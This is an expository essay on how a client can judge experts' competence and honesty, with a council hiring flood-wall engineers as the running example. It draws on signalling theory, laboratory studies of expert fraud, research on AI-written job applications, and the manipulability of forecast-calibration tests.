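Reputation did little when experts competed on price. In the earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, experts undertreated 61% of big problems when clients could not recognise individual experts and 59% when they could. Mimra and colleagues found that experts who had cheated cut their prices, and clients came back. These experts charged 7.30 on average for the full remedy before they first undertreated someone, and 6.04 afterwards. The full remedy cost 6 to provide, so an honest expert earned almost nothing from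 it at that price.

With fixed prices, an expert who had cheated could not win clients back with a discount, and clients returned to him less often. But reputation mainly reduced undertreatment, the fraud that clients could see. Overcharging stayed common. It was lower when clients saw everyone's dealings, but not when the researchers repeated the test with fixed prices of 3 and 7.

The experts also exploited their reputations, much as Sobel's theory would suggest. At fixed prices, they undertreated 23% of big problems in the first eight rounds and 87% in the last seven. The later figure is weak evidence, because by then the researchers had cut the price of the full remedy to half its cost. The ninth round is better evidence, because prices had not yet changed and the averages imply that experts undertreated roughly 65% of big problems. They seem to have stopped protecting their reputations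 as soon as they had little left to earn from them.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In his study of car mechanics, Henry Schneider sometimes gave an address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and sometimes said he was about to move away. According to Mimra and colleagues, he found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced cheating. The mechanics may have doubted that a stranger would come back, or known that the customer would never detect the fraud.

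Reputation may also harm clients by leading good experts to try to keep their records looking normal, according to a theory by Ely and Välimäki that Mimra and colleagues describe. A mechanic who has seen several badly damaged cars in a row may skip a repair that the next one needs, for fear of looking like a cheat. Mimra and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin in which a visible record always raised experts' earnings, even where theory predicted that it would lower them, so this harm may not be common.

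### What to ask of rivals and records

The council should get each engineer's figure in writing before she hears the others' figures or learns what the council expects. This prevents her from copying an answer, though she may still guess it. At least one engineer should work for somebody who would suffer from an unnecessarily high wall. The council should also ask how each engineer reached her answer, because two answers from the same formula should count as one opinion.

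Very close agreement between advisers can be a sign that their opinions are not independent. If two engineers work independently and each is typically off by half a metre, their estimates should fall within ten centimetres of each other only about one time in nine. They would agree this closely on five walls in a row only about once in 55,000 times. Engineers who do so may be colluding, one may be copying the other, or both may trust the same textbook, and in any of these cases the client gained nothing by paying for a second opinion.

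Constant disagreement can be just as uninformative. If the contractor's engineer always asks for more and the taxpayers' engineer always asks for less, whatever the river is like, the council could have predicted both answers from who employs them. It should look for cases where one of them conceded something.

When an engineer presents her record, the council should ask which of her past recommendations anyone checked, and how much she could have gained by lying in them. If she once told a client that he did not need the work she hoped to sell him, that is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence if the work was small and she knew that a large contract was coming.

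A record with no unpopular advice is also a warning sign. Over a long career, an engineer who reports what she finds will sometimes contradict her colleagues and clients. If she never has, she may have been unusually lucky in her clients, or she may have been telling them what they already believed. The council can make dissent safer by promising not to hold it against her, but she has to believe the promise, and the council may find it hard to keep.

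Finally, the council should be careful with an engineer who answers complaints about her last job by lowering her fee. In the laboratory, clients hired experts who did this, and the experts went on cheating them. Before accepting the lower fee, the council should work out whether it would still cover a proper survey of the river.

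## Telling costly signals of competence from cheap ones

An engineer who wants the flood wall contract may back up her word with a long proposal, a list of degrees, letters from colleagues and an offer to put down a deposit. A bad engineer would find some of these hard to copy but could buy others in an afternoon, and the council cannot tell which are which from the price alone.

### When a cost separates good from bad

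*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of costly signals. In its main example, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Workers can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to their output. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker one half, counting time and effort as well as money.

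Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. It would cost a less able worker 1.5, so he doesn't qualify, but it costs an able worker only 0.75, so he does. The employer then finds that the educated workers produce 2 and the others 1, so he has no reason to change his pay scale. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Both kinds of worker would qualify if the requirement were below 1, and neither would if it were above 2.

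If the less able worker's cost also falls to one half, a requirement of 1.5 costs him 0.75 too, so he also qualifies. The employer cannot separate the two kinds of worker by raising the requirement, because both will meet any requirement below 2 and neither will meet one above it. Spence makes the same point with a cost of 1 for everybody.

So a high cost is not enough to make a signal informative. The cost has to be higher for the people the client wants to avoid. The same arithmetic gives these results for other costs, with a raise of 1 still at stake:

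| Cost per unit, less able | Cost per unit, able | Requirements that separate them | Least an able worker must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | None | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.8 |

Education at 10 a unit is very expensive, but the employer learns nothing from it. Halving both of the original costs does no harm, because the employer can require twice as much education and the able worker spends the same as before. In the last row, a new tool halves the cost for less able workers but cuts it by only a fifth for able ones. The able worker then pays less per unit but has to buy so many more units that he spends 0.8 instead of 0.5. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds a similar effect in a model of AI writing tools, where the extra output that able people need to stand out can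 outweigh the effort the tools save them.

An engineering firm's grand office is a poor signal of competence. The rent is the same for good and bad firms, and a firm that has profited for years from specifying thicker walls than its clients need may find it easier to pay.

Separation can also leave everyone worse off. If half of all workers were able and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5 units, able workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education and less able workers get 1. A requirement can even persist when it conveys no information. If the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is less able, everyone does better to buy 0.4 units than to buy none, and he learns nothing about who is able.

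Unlike the council, Spence's employer finds out what a worker produces some time after hiring him, which keeps the employer's beliefs about education accurate. If the council wrongly believes that engineers with a certain diploma are better at estimating floods, it will not discover its mistake during twenty dry years.

### Signals and demonstrations

A less able worker in Spence's example could get the education but decides that it isn't worth it. A demonstration, by contrast, is a performance that the client can check and that nobody could produce without the ability it shows. In Vaccari's model, a written application, which AI can help to produce, is close to the first kind of signal, and a supervised work trial, which each applicant has to do alone, is close to the second.

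A client needs to know roughly how much an impostor would gain by sending a signal in order to interpret it correctly. If qualifying raised a worker's pay by 10 instead of 1, the requirement would have to rise from 1.5 to between 10 and 20, because everyone would meet the old one. A signal that has worked well for small contracts can therefore fail for a large one, such as a flood wall. A demonstration doesn't depend on the stakes in this way, although higher stakes make cheating the supervisor more tempting.

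The council could arrange a demonstration if marks on an old bridge showed how high another river rose in a past flood. It could give each engineer the rainfall figures and a map of the valley, put her in a room without a telephone, and ask her to calculate the level. An engineer who comes close to the mark has shown that she can turn rainfall into water levels, but not that she can estimate a hundred-year flood from forty years of records, which is the harder part of the job.

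Honesty can't be tested the way competence can, because a dishonest engineer can do anything an honest one can, and will even tell the truth when it benefits her. Evidence about motive therefore has to come from acts that would leave someone who intends to cheat worse off.

### Paying to make a promise believable

Research on credible commitment deals with this problem, mostly between governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost in a brief on how states and companies can show their intentions. All four have equivalents for the engineer:

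- **Sunk costs** are costs she bears from the start, whatever she does later. She might install river gauges at her own expense.
- **Tied hands** are public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. She might announce that she will never take money from a firm that builds what she designs.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future. She might agree to pay for an outside inspection of her accounts every year.
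- **Reducible costs** are costs she pays up front but can recover through her later conduct. She might put down a deposit that the council returns if she keeps her promise.

The gauges are the weakest evidence of motive, because they cost her the same whether or not she then cheats. An honest engineer loses almost nothing by making the public commitment, while a dishonest one stands to lose a good deal, but only if somebody can see her break it. She should therefore promise not to take money from builders, which bank records might reveal, rather than promise to recommend the right height, which nobody could check. A cheat can stop the yearly inspections once she has the contract, but the council will at least notice.

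A deposit can separate honest engineers from dishonest ones if cheating makes its loss likely enough. Suppose an engineer deposits 200,000 euros and loses it if an inspector finds that she took a secret commission. The inspector has a 25% chance of catching an engineer who took one and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing one who didn't. The deposit then costs the dishonest engineer 50,000 euros on average and the honest one 2,000. If the contract is worth 30,000 euros to an honest engineer and 45,000 to one who also collects the commission, only the honest one gains by signing. A dishonest engineer could still sign and then refuse the commission. The council would be wrong about her character, but she would no longer have a reason to over-specify the wall.

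All of this assumes both sides see the costs the same way. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that a signal can be costly without anyone intending it.

### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

If a council's two engineers contradict each other, the council can try to settle the question itself or judge the engineers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the first option is extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a large advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts. The table adds what it would take to fake each one.

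| Evidence | What an impostor has to do | Who bears the cost | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Sound fluent and always have a reply | The rival who has to expose her | Competence |
| Agreement of other experts | Find colleagues who will repeat her view | Those colleagues, if the error comes out | Competence |
| Credentials | Pass the exams or forge the certificate | The student, in years of work | Competence |
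| Interests | Keep quiet about who pays her | The honest adviser who turns money down | Motive |
| Track record | Get checkable answers right, or hide the wrong ones | The adviser and her earlier clients | Competence, and motive only at similar stakes |

Only the evidence about interests is mainly about motive, and it is also the easiest to fake, because hiding a payment takes no skill.

#### Argument

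The council usually cannot judge whether an engineer's premises are true or whether they support her conclusion, but Goldman thinks it can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one engineer rebuts every point and her rival leaves the main objections unanswered, the council has some reason to think the first engineer knows more. Goldman is more cautious about quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without being better informed.

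Rebuttals are also weaker evidence of competence than they look. A council that can't assess an argument can't assess a rebuttal either, so an impostor only needs a plausible reply to everything. Her rival then has to explain why each reply is wrong, and the council can't follow the explanation. A live debate at least gives the impostor less time to think of replies than an exchange of letters would.

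#### Agreement

Goldman's general condition for experts is that a colleague's agreement with the engineer adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong.

Suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time. If her colleague endorses 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, his endorsement raises the chance that she is right to 92%. If he endorses 90% of her answers whether they are right or wrong, the chance stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if he endorses only 40% of her answers, again regardless of whether they are right, so a colleague's critical manner does not prove that his approval is informative.

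The philosopher John Pollock defended counting experts in a reply that Goldman prints in a footnote. He argued that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none until learning otherwise. Goldman answers that connections are too common for the novice to assume this, since people in one field are often influenced by the same third person.

Goldman seems right about that, but his condition leaves room for a better defence of consensus. An expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees adds support to the colleague's view, even though he did not start from scratch. Goldman accepts that novices may have reason to expect such criticism among scientists, and that numbers may settle the matter when nearly all the experts are on one side. Such broad agreement is also hard to fake. An impostor can easily collect three friendly signatures,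 but she would struggle to buy the support of almost everyone in a profession where people make their names by proving each other wrong.

#### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods and facts that they consider fundamental, so if the examiners are wrong, the certificate shows that the student has learned their mistakes. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many credentials.

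An expert's training can be evidence of competence for two reasons. Goldman argues that some experts prove themselves by results anyone can see, and that if they train others, the students have probably learned some of the same skills. It also follows from Spence's work that completing a course would be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing, as long as less able people found it much harder to finish.

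The reply about training is weakest for hundred-year floods, because no teacher has a visible record of getting them right. Spence's reply still applies, but only to abilities that make the course easier, since he notes that the cost of a signal can vary with one ability and not with another. For example, a hydrology degree is harder for students who are bad at mathematics but no harder for those who are dishonest.

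Both replies also hold only if the student sat the exam herself. According to a notice cited in *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants has held all its session-based exams in test centres since March 2026.

#### Interests and track records

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund mainly studies of drugs that already look promising, which could explain some of the gap without bias. The gap is still a good reason to discount a favourable report from a company and to take an unfavourable one seriously.

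A novice can often find out who pays an individual expert, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because they all compete for the same funds. In such a field, other experts' agreement and examiners' approval may both come from the same bias.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 means little to most people now, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. Many such successes would be hard to explain by luck, especially if each question had thousands of possible answers, though it takes statistics to say how many are enough. An engineer's work may similarly go untested until a flood that may not come for a century.

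### What happened when good writing became cheap

Workers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, apply with a price and a short written proposal. Until late 2022, writing a proposal that addressed the details of the job took some effort. Large language models then made it almost effortless, and the platform's records show how employers reacted.

#### What Galdin and Silbert measured

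*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and marked down text that workers had copied from their own earlier proposals.

Before ChatGPT's release, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering his price by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same increase in score helped only as much as lowering his price by $14.85.

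The old signal took little effort, as workers applied about a minute and a half, on average, after opening a job posting. But those who spent longer wrote proposals that fitted the job better, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This supports Spence's point that a signal can work even if it takes little effort, as long as good workers are more willing to send it.

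The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer fitted the job less well. In the later period, a proposal's score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. This result is less certain because it rests on 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

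Proposals did not all start to look the same. Their scores varied more than before, but employers gave less weight to the differences.

#### What they simulated

Galdin and Silbert's figures on who loses work come from a simulation. They estimated workers' abilities with a model of the market before ChatGPT, and then calculated how hiring would change if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lost work partly because they tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price alone.

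Lower wages made up for weaker workers, so employers were hardly affected, and the total gains from trade fell by only 1%. The simulated 19% and 14% describe a more extreme case than the one Galdin and Silbert observed, because real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

#### Other evidence

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform but looked at different kinds of jobs and measured how many keywords a letter shared with the job posting. After the platform launched its writing tool, workers used it for 17% of letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and the correlation with a job offer fell by 79%. The weakest writers improved their letters most. Access to the tool also seemed to bring workers more replies, but the effect was statistically weak and faded after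 two months.

Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews, whose correlation with replies rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. An engineer starting her career would face the same disadvantage with a council that trusted only track records.

*Labor market signals* (2026), by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. The paper also concludes that hiring may become less efficient, but that estimate comes from modeling.

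AI can also make a signal more informative. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested this with job applications and startup pitches. According to Columbia Business School's *AI’s Wrench in the Job Application Process* (2025), more than 1,100 people each wrote two texts in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators then tried to identify the experts.

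ChatGPT lowered the evaluators' accuracy by 4–9%. But it raised their accuracy for writers from countries where English is not the main language, because it mainly helped experts among them explain what they knew. Spence's model would predict this, since a tool that makes a signal easier for everyone to produce can still improve the signal if it helps experts most.

These studies examine freelance jobs, cover letters and pitches, whereas an engineering contract would normally involve more checks. But a council that judges firms by how carefully they tailor their proposals relies on the same signal as the employers on Freelancer.com. It also has less chance to learn that the signal has weakened, because a town may build only one flood wall in a generation, while those employers had thousands of finished jobs to learn from.

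### How to grade a signal

The council can put any evidence that an adviser offers through the following steps.

1. **Decide what the signal should show.** It should be evidence of competence at a particular task or of a particular motive. "She is a serious professional" is too vague to test.
2. **Find the cheapest fake.** The council should ask what a bad adviser would have to spend to produce the same thing today, including by hiring someone or using a language model. An old answer may be badly out of date.
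3. **Compare the fake with the prize.** The signal separates good advisers from bad ones only if the fake costs more than a bad adviser would gain by being believed. The genuine signal must also cost a good adviser less than she would gain.
4. **Ask who would notice a fake.** A penalty for lying is worth nothing if nobody will look, or if the truth will come out only after the adviser has died.
5. **Look for a cheaper check.** *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which a costly screening rule selects exactly the same people as a free ranking based on what the employer can already see. In such a case the cost is pure waste.

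Applied to the engineer's offers, the steps give these grades:

| What she offers | Cheapest fake | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A sixty-page proposal about the town's river | An evening with a language model | Almost worthless as a signal, though its data may be worth checking |
| A degree in hydrology | A forged certificate, which a call to the university would expose | Fair evidence of competence, none of motive |
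| Letters from three colleagues | Three favours | Weak, unless the colleagues had a reason to object |
| A deposit that she loses if she takes a commission | An average loss of 50,000 euros | Good evidence of motive, if an inspector really looks |
| A supervised calculation of a known flood | Getting the answer in advance | Good evidence of competence at that calculation |

If she passes only on competence, the council should ask for something that would be expensive for a skilled cheat, such as the deposit, rather than a second degree. If she passes only on motive, it should ask her to do a calculation under supervision.

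In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Either can show whether a programmer can program. But the council should grade a work trial as evidence of competence only, since a dishonest adviser can behave well on a small job to win a larger one.

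## Testing advisers by their predictions

An engineer who calculates one past flood under supervision shows the council one skill on one afternoon. The council could learn more by asking her every week whether the river will pass the two-metre mark and recording her answers. Such forecasts are usually probabilities, which are hard to judge one at a time because a forecast of 70% may have been right even if the river stays low.

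### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, the council groups the weeks by the probability she gave. If she said 70% in 50 weeks and the river passed the mark in 34 of them, or 68%, the gap is two percentage points. Her calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often she gave each probability.

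A forecaster who knows the true chances and reports them will be calibrated in the long run, but someone who knows very little can be calibrated too. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

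The second forecaster had to know that it rains half the time, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts, whatever the weather turns out to be. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that journals repeatedly rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

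### Passing by tossing a coin

An ignorant forecaster must randomize to be sure of being calibrated. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses an older proof by Oakes that no fixed rule is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. If the river passed the mark in exactly those weeks when the rule gave less than 50%, every forecast below 50% would be too low and every other forecast too high. But the river's level can't depend on a coin that the forecaster has only just tossed.

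The forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and for each figure he tracks the difference between the actual number of high-water weeks and the number his forecasts implied. Suppose the river has passed the mark in two more weeks than expected when he said 40%, and in two fewer when he said 50%. He now tosses a coin to decide which of the two figures to announce.

| This week the river | Error if he said 40% | Error if he said 50% | Average change |
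|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the mark | Rises from 2 to 2.6 | Falls from 2 to 1.5 | +0.05 |
| Stays below it | Falls from 2 to 1.6 | Rises from 2 to 2.5 | +0.05 |

His total error grows by an average of 0.05 a week, whatever the river does, which gives a long-run calibration error of about five percentage points. With steps of 2%, it would be about one point. If the two tallies differ in size, he uses a weighted coin. He can always find either a neighbouring pair like this or a figure with no error, because the river cannot pass the mark less often than he predicts in his 0% weeks or more often than he predicts in his 100% weeks. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) presents a simple procedure based on hedging between forecasts.

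Hart proves that *N*³ periods are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*. So 1,000 daily forecasts, or less than three years of them, are enough to keep the expected error to at most ten percentage points.

### Why a cleverer test does not help

The natural response is to look for a better test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that this search fails for a very wide class of tests. His argument has the same structure as Hart's proof for calibration:

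1. The council announces a test that passes truthful experts at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth about the river is.
2. If a forecaster knew the process that produces the river's levels, including any chance in it, he could report that process and pass 95% of the time.
3. So for every process that nature might use, the forecaster has a reply that passes.
4. By the minimax theorem, a player who has a good reply to each of his opponent's strategies also has a single random strategy that is good against all of them.
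5. An ignorant forecaster who uses that strategy passes about 95% of the time, whatever the river does.

The fourth step looks like a fallacy. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. The step is valid in his proof because each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. (Sandroni relied on a more general minimax theorem by Fan.)

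The argument proves that a winning strategy exists without showing how to find it, so an impostor facing a complicated test might never work it out. He also has to know the test in advance. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, though, because Shmaya extended the result to tests that use an endless series of forecasts and outcomes.

#### Ten water levels

A simple example shows how easy cheating can be. The council divides the possible heights of next year's biggest flood into ten bands and asks a forecaster for the probability of each. It rejects the forecaster's theory if the flood falls in the band they rated least likely.

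A true expert can always name a band with at most a 10% chance of flooding, because ten probabilities that add up to 100% cannot all be above 10%. He therefore fails at most one time in ten. An ignorant forecaster picks a band at random and calls it the least likely. Wherever the flood ends up, the chance that he picked that band is exactly one in ten, so he also passes 90% of the time.

The expert will often do better than that. If her least likely band has a 1% chance, she fails once in a hundred years, and over a long enough period the council would notice the difference. But on a river where all ten bands are equally likely, she fails as often as he does, so a council that wants her to pass even there has to use a standard that he can meet too.

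A test that compares a forecaster with a benchmark is no harder to fool. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that a forecaster passes if his theory gave the actual course of events a higher probability than some standard theory did. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible sequences. An impostor can start with the benchmark's probabilities, pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and divide its probability among the others. He then beats the benchmark on the other 1,023 sequences without having learned anything about the events. His margin is tiny, so a client should ask how far a forecaster beat the benchmark as well as whether he did.

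### Ways round the result

All of this depends on requiring that the test almost never fail a true expert, whatever the truth is. Stewart shows that testing generally works if the client already has some beliefs about how the world might behave and accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. But an expert whose true theory seems far-fetched to the client may then fail.

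#### Limiting the theories

The client can also restrict what forecasters may claim. Suppose everyone knows that the river floods with the same probability every year, either 10% or 40%, and the forecaster has to say which. In fifty years the council should see about five floods or about twenty, so a forecaster who guesses has an even chance of being caught. The rules don't let him hedge with a mixture of the two theories, which would start at 25% and adjust as the floods come in. Pomatto proves that the general condition for a test to work is that some mixture of the permitted theories makes predictions far from those of every permitted theory.

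The council has to be right about the restriction, and a fixed yearly probability would be wrong if the climate were changing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) add in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that a client who knew the process was this simple could work out the probabilities from the data without an expert.

Some restrictions that sound strong are still too weak to expose an impostor. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, assume the client knows that the order of wet and dry years carries no information. An impostor can still pass every test that is fair to experts if the record is finite. He can't if the record is infinite, but no town has an infinite record.

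Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, describe a more practical test for processes whose long-run pattern an expert can learn. The expert names a date by which she will have seen enough to predict future frequencies precisely, and the client tests that prediction. A town that needs a wall now can't use this test, because it would have to wait for the date and then for the data.

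#### Asking about things that may not happen

A weekly forecaster reveals only her predictions given the events that actually occurred, not what she would have predicted had events gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an impostor can pass any test that is fair to experts and based only on such forecasts. To screen out impostors, the client needs the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after".

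In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of whole theories that no impostor can be sure of passing. But a whole theory must give a probability after every possible history. If the engineer is forecasting whether it will flood in each of twenty years, she must supply 1,048,575 probabilities. She could hand over a program that calculates them, but it may not capture the judgement the council wanted to hire her for.

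The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because although any strategy the impostor uses will fail on many sequences, those sequences may be unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni concede that, given any finite list of processes that might be at work, the impostor can make himself almost certain to pass under all of them.

#### Setting forecasters against each other

A test that compares two forecasters is harder to fool than a test of one. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking how often the event happens under each combination of forecasts. Suppose that in some weeks one engineer gives a 40% chance that the river will pass the high-water mark and the other gives 30%. The river can't pass the mark in both 40% and 30% of those weeks, so if they disagree like this often enough, at least one of them must fail. Over 200 such weeks, the first expects about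 80 high-water weeks and the second about 60. If either is right, chance would rarely produce the other's number.

An engineer who knows the true chances passes this test whatever her rival does. A rival who doesn't know them fails unless the truth falls within a small set of possibilities ("small" again in a mathematical sense that doesn't tell us how likely those possibilities are). *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that identifies the informed one of two experts within a fixed time and with any desired reliability.

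The fourth step of Sandroni's argument assumes that the forecaster has no informed rival. If nature tosses a coin to choose between a wet process and a dry one, a lone forecaster who reports the average of the two is in effect truthful, since no record could contradict him. But a rival who knows how the coin landed will beat him.

All this requires someone who is informed. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reports that Olszewski and Sandroni later showed that two ignorant experts can each pass a comparative test, even with endless data. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two impostors can almost never both pass, but it fails some true experts. If both engineers learned the same faulty formula, their predictions never differ, so the test has nothing to compare.

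#### Paying by the outcome

The council could offer the adviser a contract that only an expert would want to sign, instead of testing her. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) uses one in which the adviser receives a payment, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

With the ten bands and a penalty of 100,000 euros, an expert on the most unpredictable river would expect to lose 10,000 euros in penalties, so the payment must be at least that much for every expert to sign. At that payment, an ignorant adviser can also sign, pick a band at random and expect to break even. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract does better if an expert is defined as someone who already knows the odds.

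They get a different answer by treating expertise as the ability to find things out. In the following case, the probabilities come from their example and the euro amounts are invented. The river passes the mark in either three out of four springs or one out of four, and nobody knows which. An expert can commission a survey for 4,000 euros that identifies the right pattern three times out of four. The council offers 36,000 euros, with a penalty of 80,000.

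| Adviser who thinks the two patterns equally likely | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn anything | 1/2 | −4,000 |
| Can use the survey | 3/8 | 2,000 |

The two hold the same opinion when they sign, yet only the expert gains. An expert who already leans strongly towards one pattern also gains, with or without the survey. But a charlatan also gains, and will sign, if he puts the chance of either pattern above 60%. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan.

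The council also needs a rough idea of how much an expert can learn and how much effort that takes, because the penalty must be large enough to make learning worthwhile. Experts who dislike risk might refuse a contract that could cost them more than they earn in a year.

### Calibrated and still misleading

The worry so far has been that advisers may be ignorant, but an adviser who knows the true odds can pass a calibration test while using her forecasts to sell something. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026; first presented in 2024) study a client who follows the adviser's forecasts as long as her record is calibrated.

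Suppose the engineer also rents out pumps, and the council hires them whenever she puts the risk of high water at 50% or more. The true risk is 80% in half of all weeks and 20% in the other half. If she reports the true risk, she rents out her pumps half the time. If she says "50%" every week, she rents them out every week, and her record is perfect because the river passes the mark in half of those weeks.

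She can't say 60% every week, though, because the river's behaviour wouldn't match that forecast. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated adviser can make her forecasts vaguer than the truth, by giving different cases the same figure, but can't make them more extreme. Within those limits, and if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, she does exactly as well as she would if she could publicly commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal. An ignorant adviser can pass too, but she can't guarantee herself as much from steering, because she doesn't know which weeks to group together.

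Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that gains from a reputation for precision but also from the time users spend on it. Precise forecasts shorten users' visits, so the platform may do best by giving vague ones.

### Scoring rules

A client can catch both the ignorant coin-tosser and the pump seller more easily by grading their forecasts than by marking each one pass or fail. The usual grade is the Brier score. To calculate it, the client records 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the squared differences between those values and the forecast probabilities. A lower score is better.

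This score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. If she believes the risk is 70% and says *r*, her expected score is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

| What she says | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score because it measures refinement as well as calibration. It is the sum of a calibration score (here the average squared gap) and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among occasions that received the same forecast. The engineer scores 0.16 if she truthfully says 80% or 20%, and 0.25 if she says 50% every week. Her calibration score is zero either way, so the whole difference is in her refinement score, which depends on her knowledge of the river.

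A client can correct bad calibration himself. If the river has passed the mark in only 40% of the weeks when an adviser said 70%, he can read her next "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that if he makes this correction every week, using only past data, he lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the adviser's calibration score, however the river behaves. He can't correct poor refinement, because relabelling the "50%" weeks doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

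The score has no natural pass mark. If a river is as unpredictable as a fair coin, even the best forecaster scores 0.25, so the council has to compare experts on the same questions. Barreras and Riascos use this comparison in a contract that pays each expert the difference between her score and her rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to gain from the contract, even with only one event to forecast. An uninformed expert declines it if he judges it by its worst case and fears that his rival knows the truth. But two uninformed experts who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus.

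The other weakness is that a forecaster is honest only if she cares more about her score than about what the client does. In a week when the true risk is 20%, saying 50% worsens the pump seller's expected score by 0.09. If renting out the pumps earns her 1,000 euros, she will stay truthful only if losing a full point of score costs her more than 11,000 euros.

### What happens when somebody keeps score

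Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known long study of expert forecasts. Over about two decades, he collected predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. On average, their predictions were little better than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained most things by one big idea predicted less accurately than those who drew on many.

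Tetlock's experts behaved very differently from the strategic forecasters in the impossibility theorems. An expert who knew nothing could have produced a calibrated record by hedging, but many of these experts were badly overconfident. The theorems are therefore a warning about what happens once advisers know the test and their income depends on passing it, not evidence that existing records are worthless.

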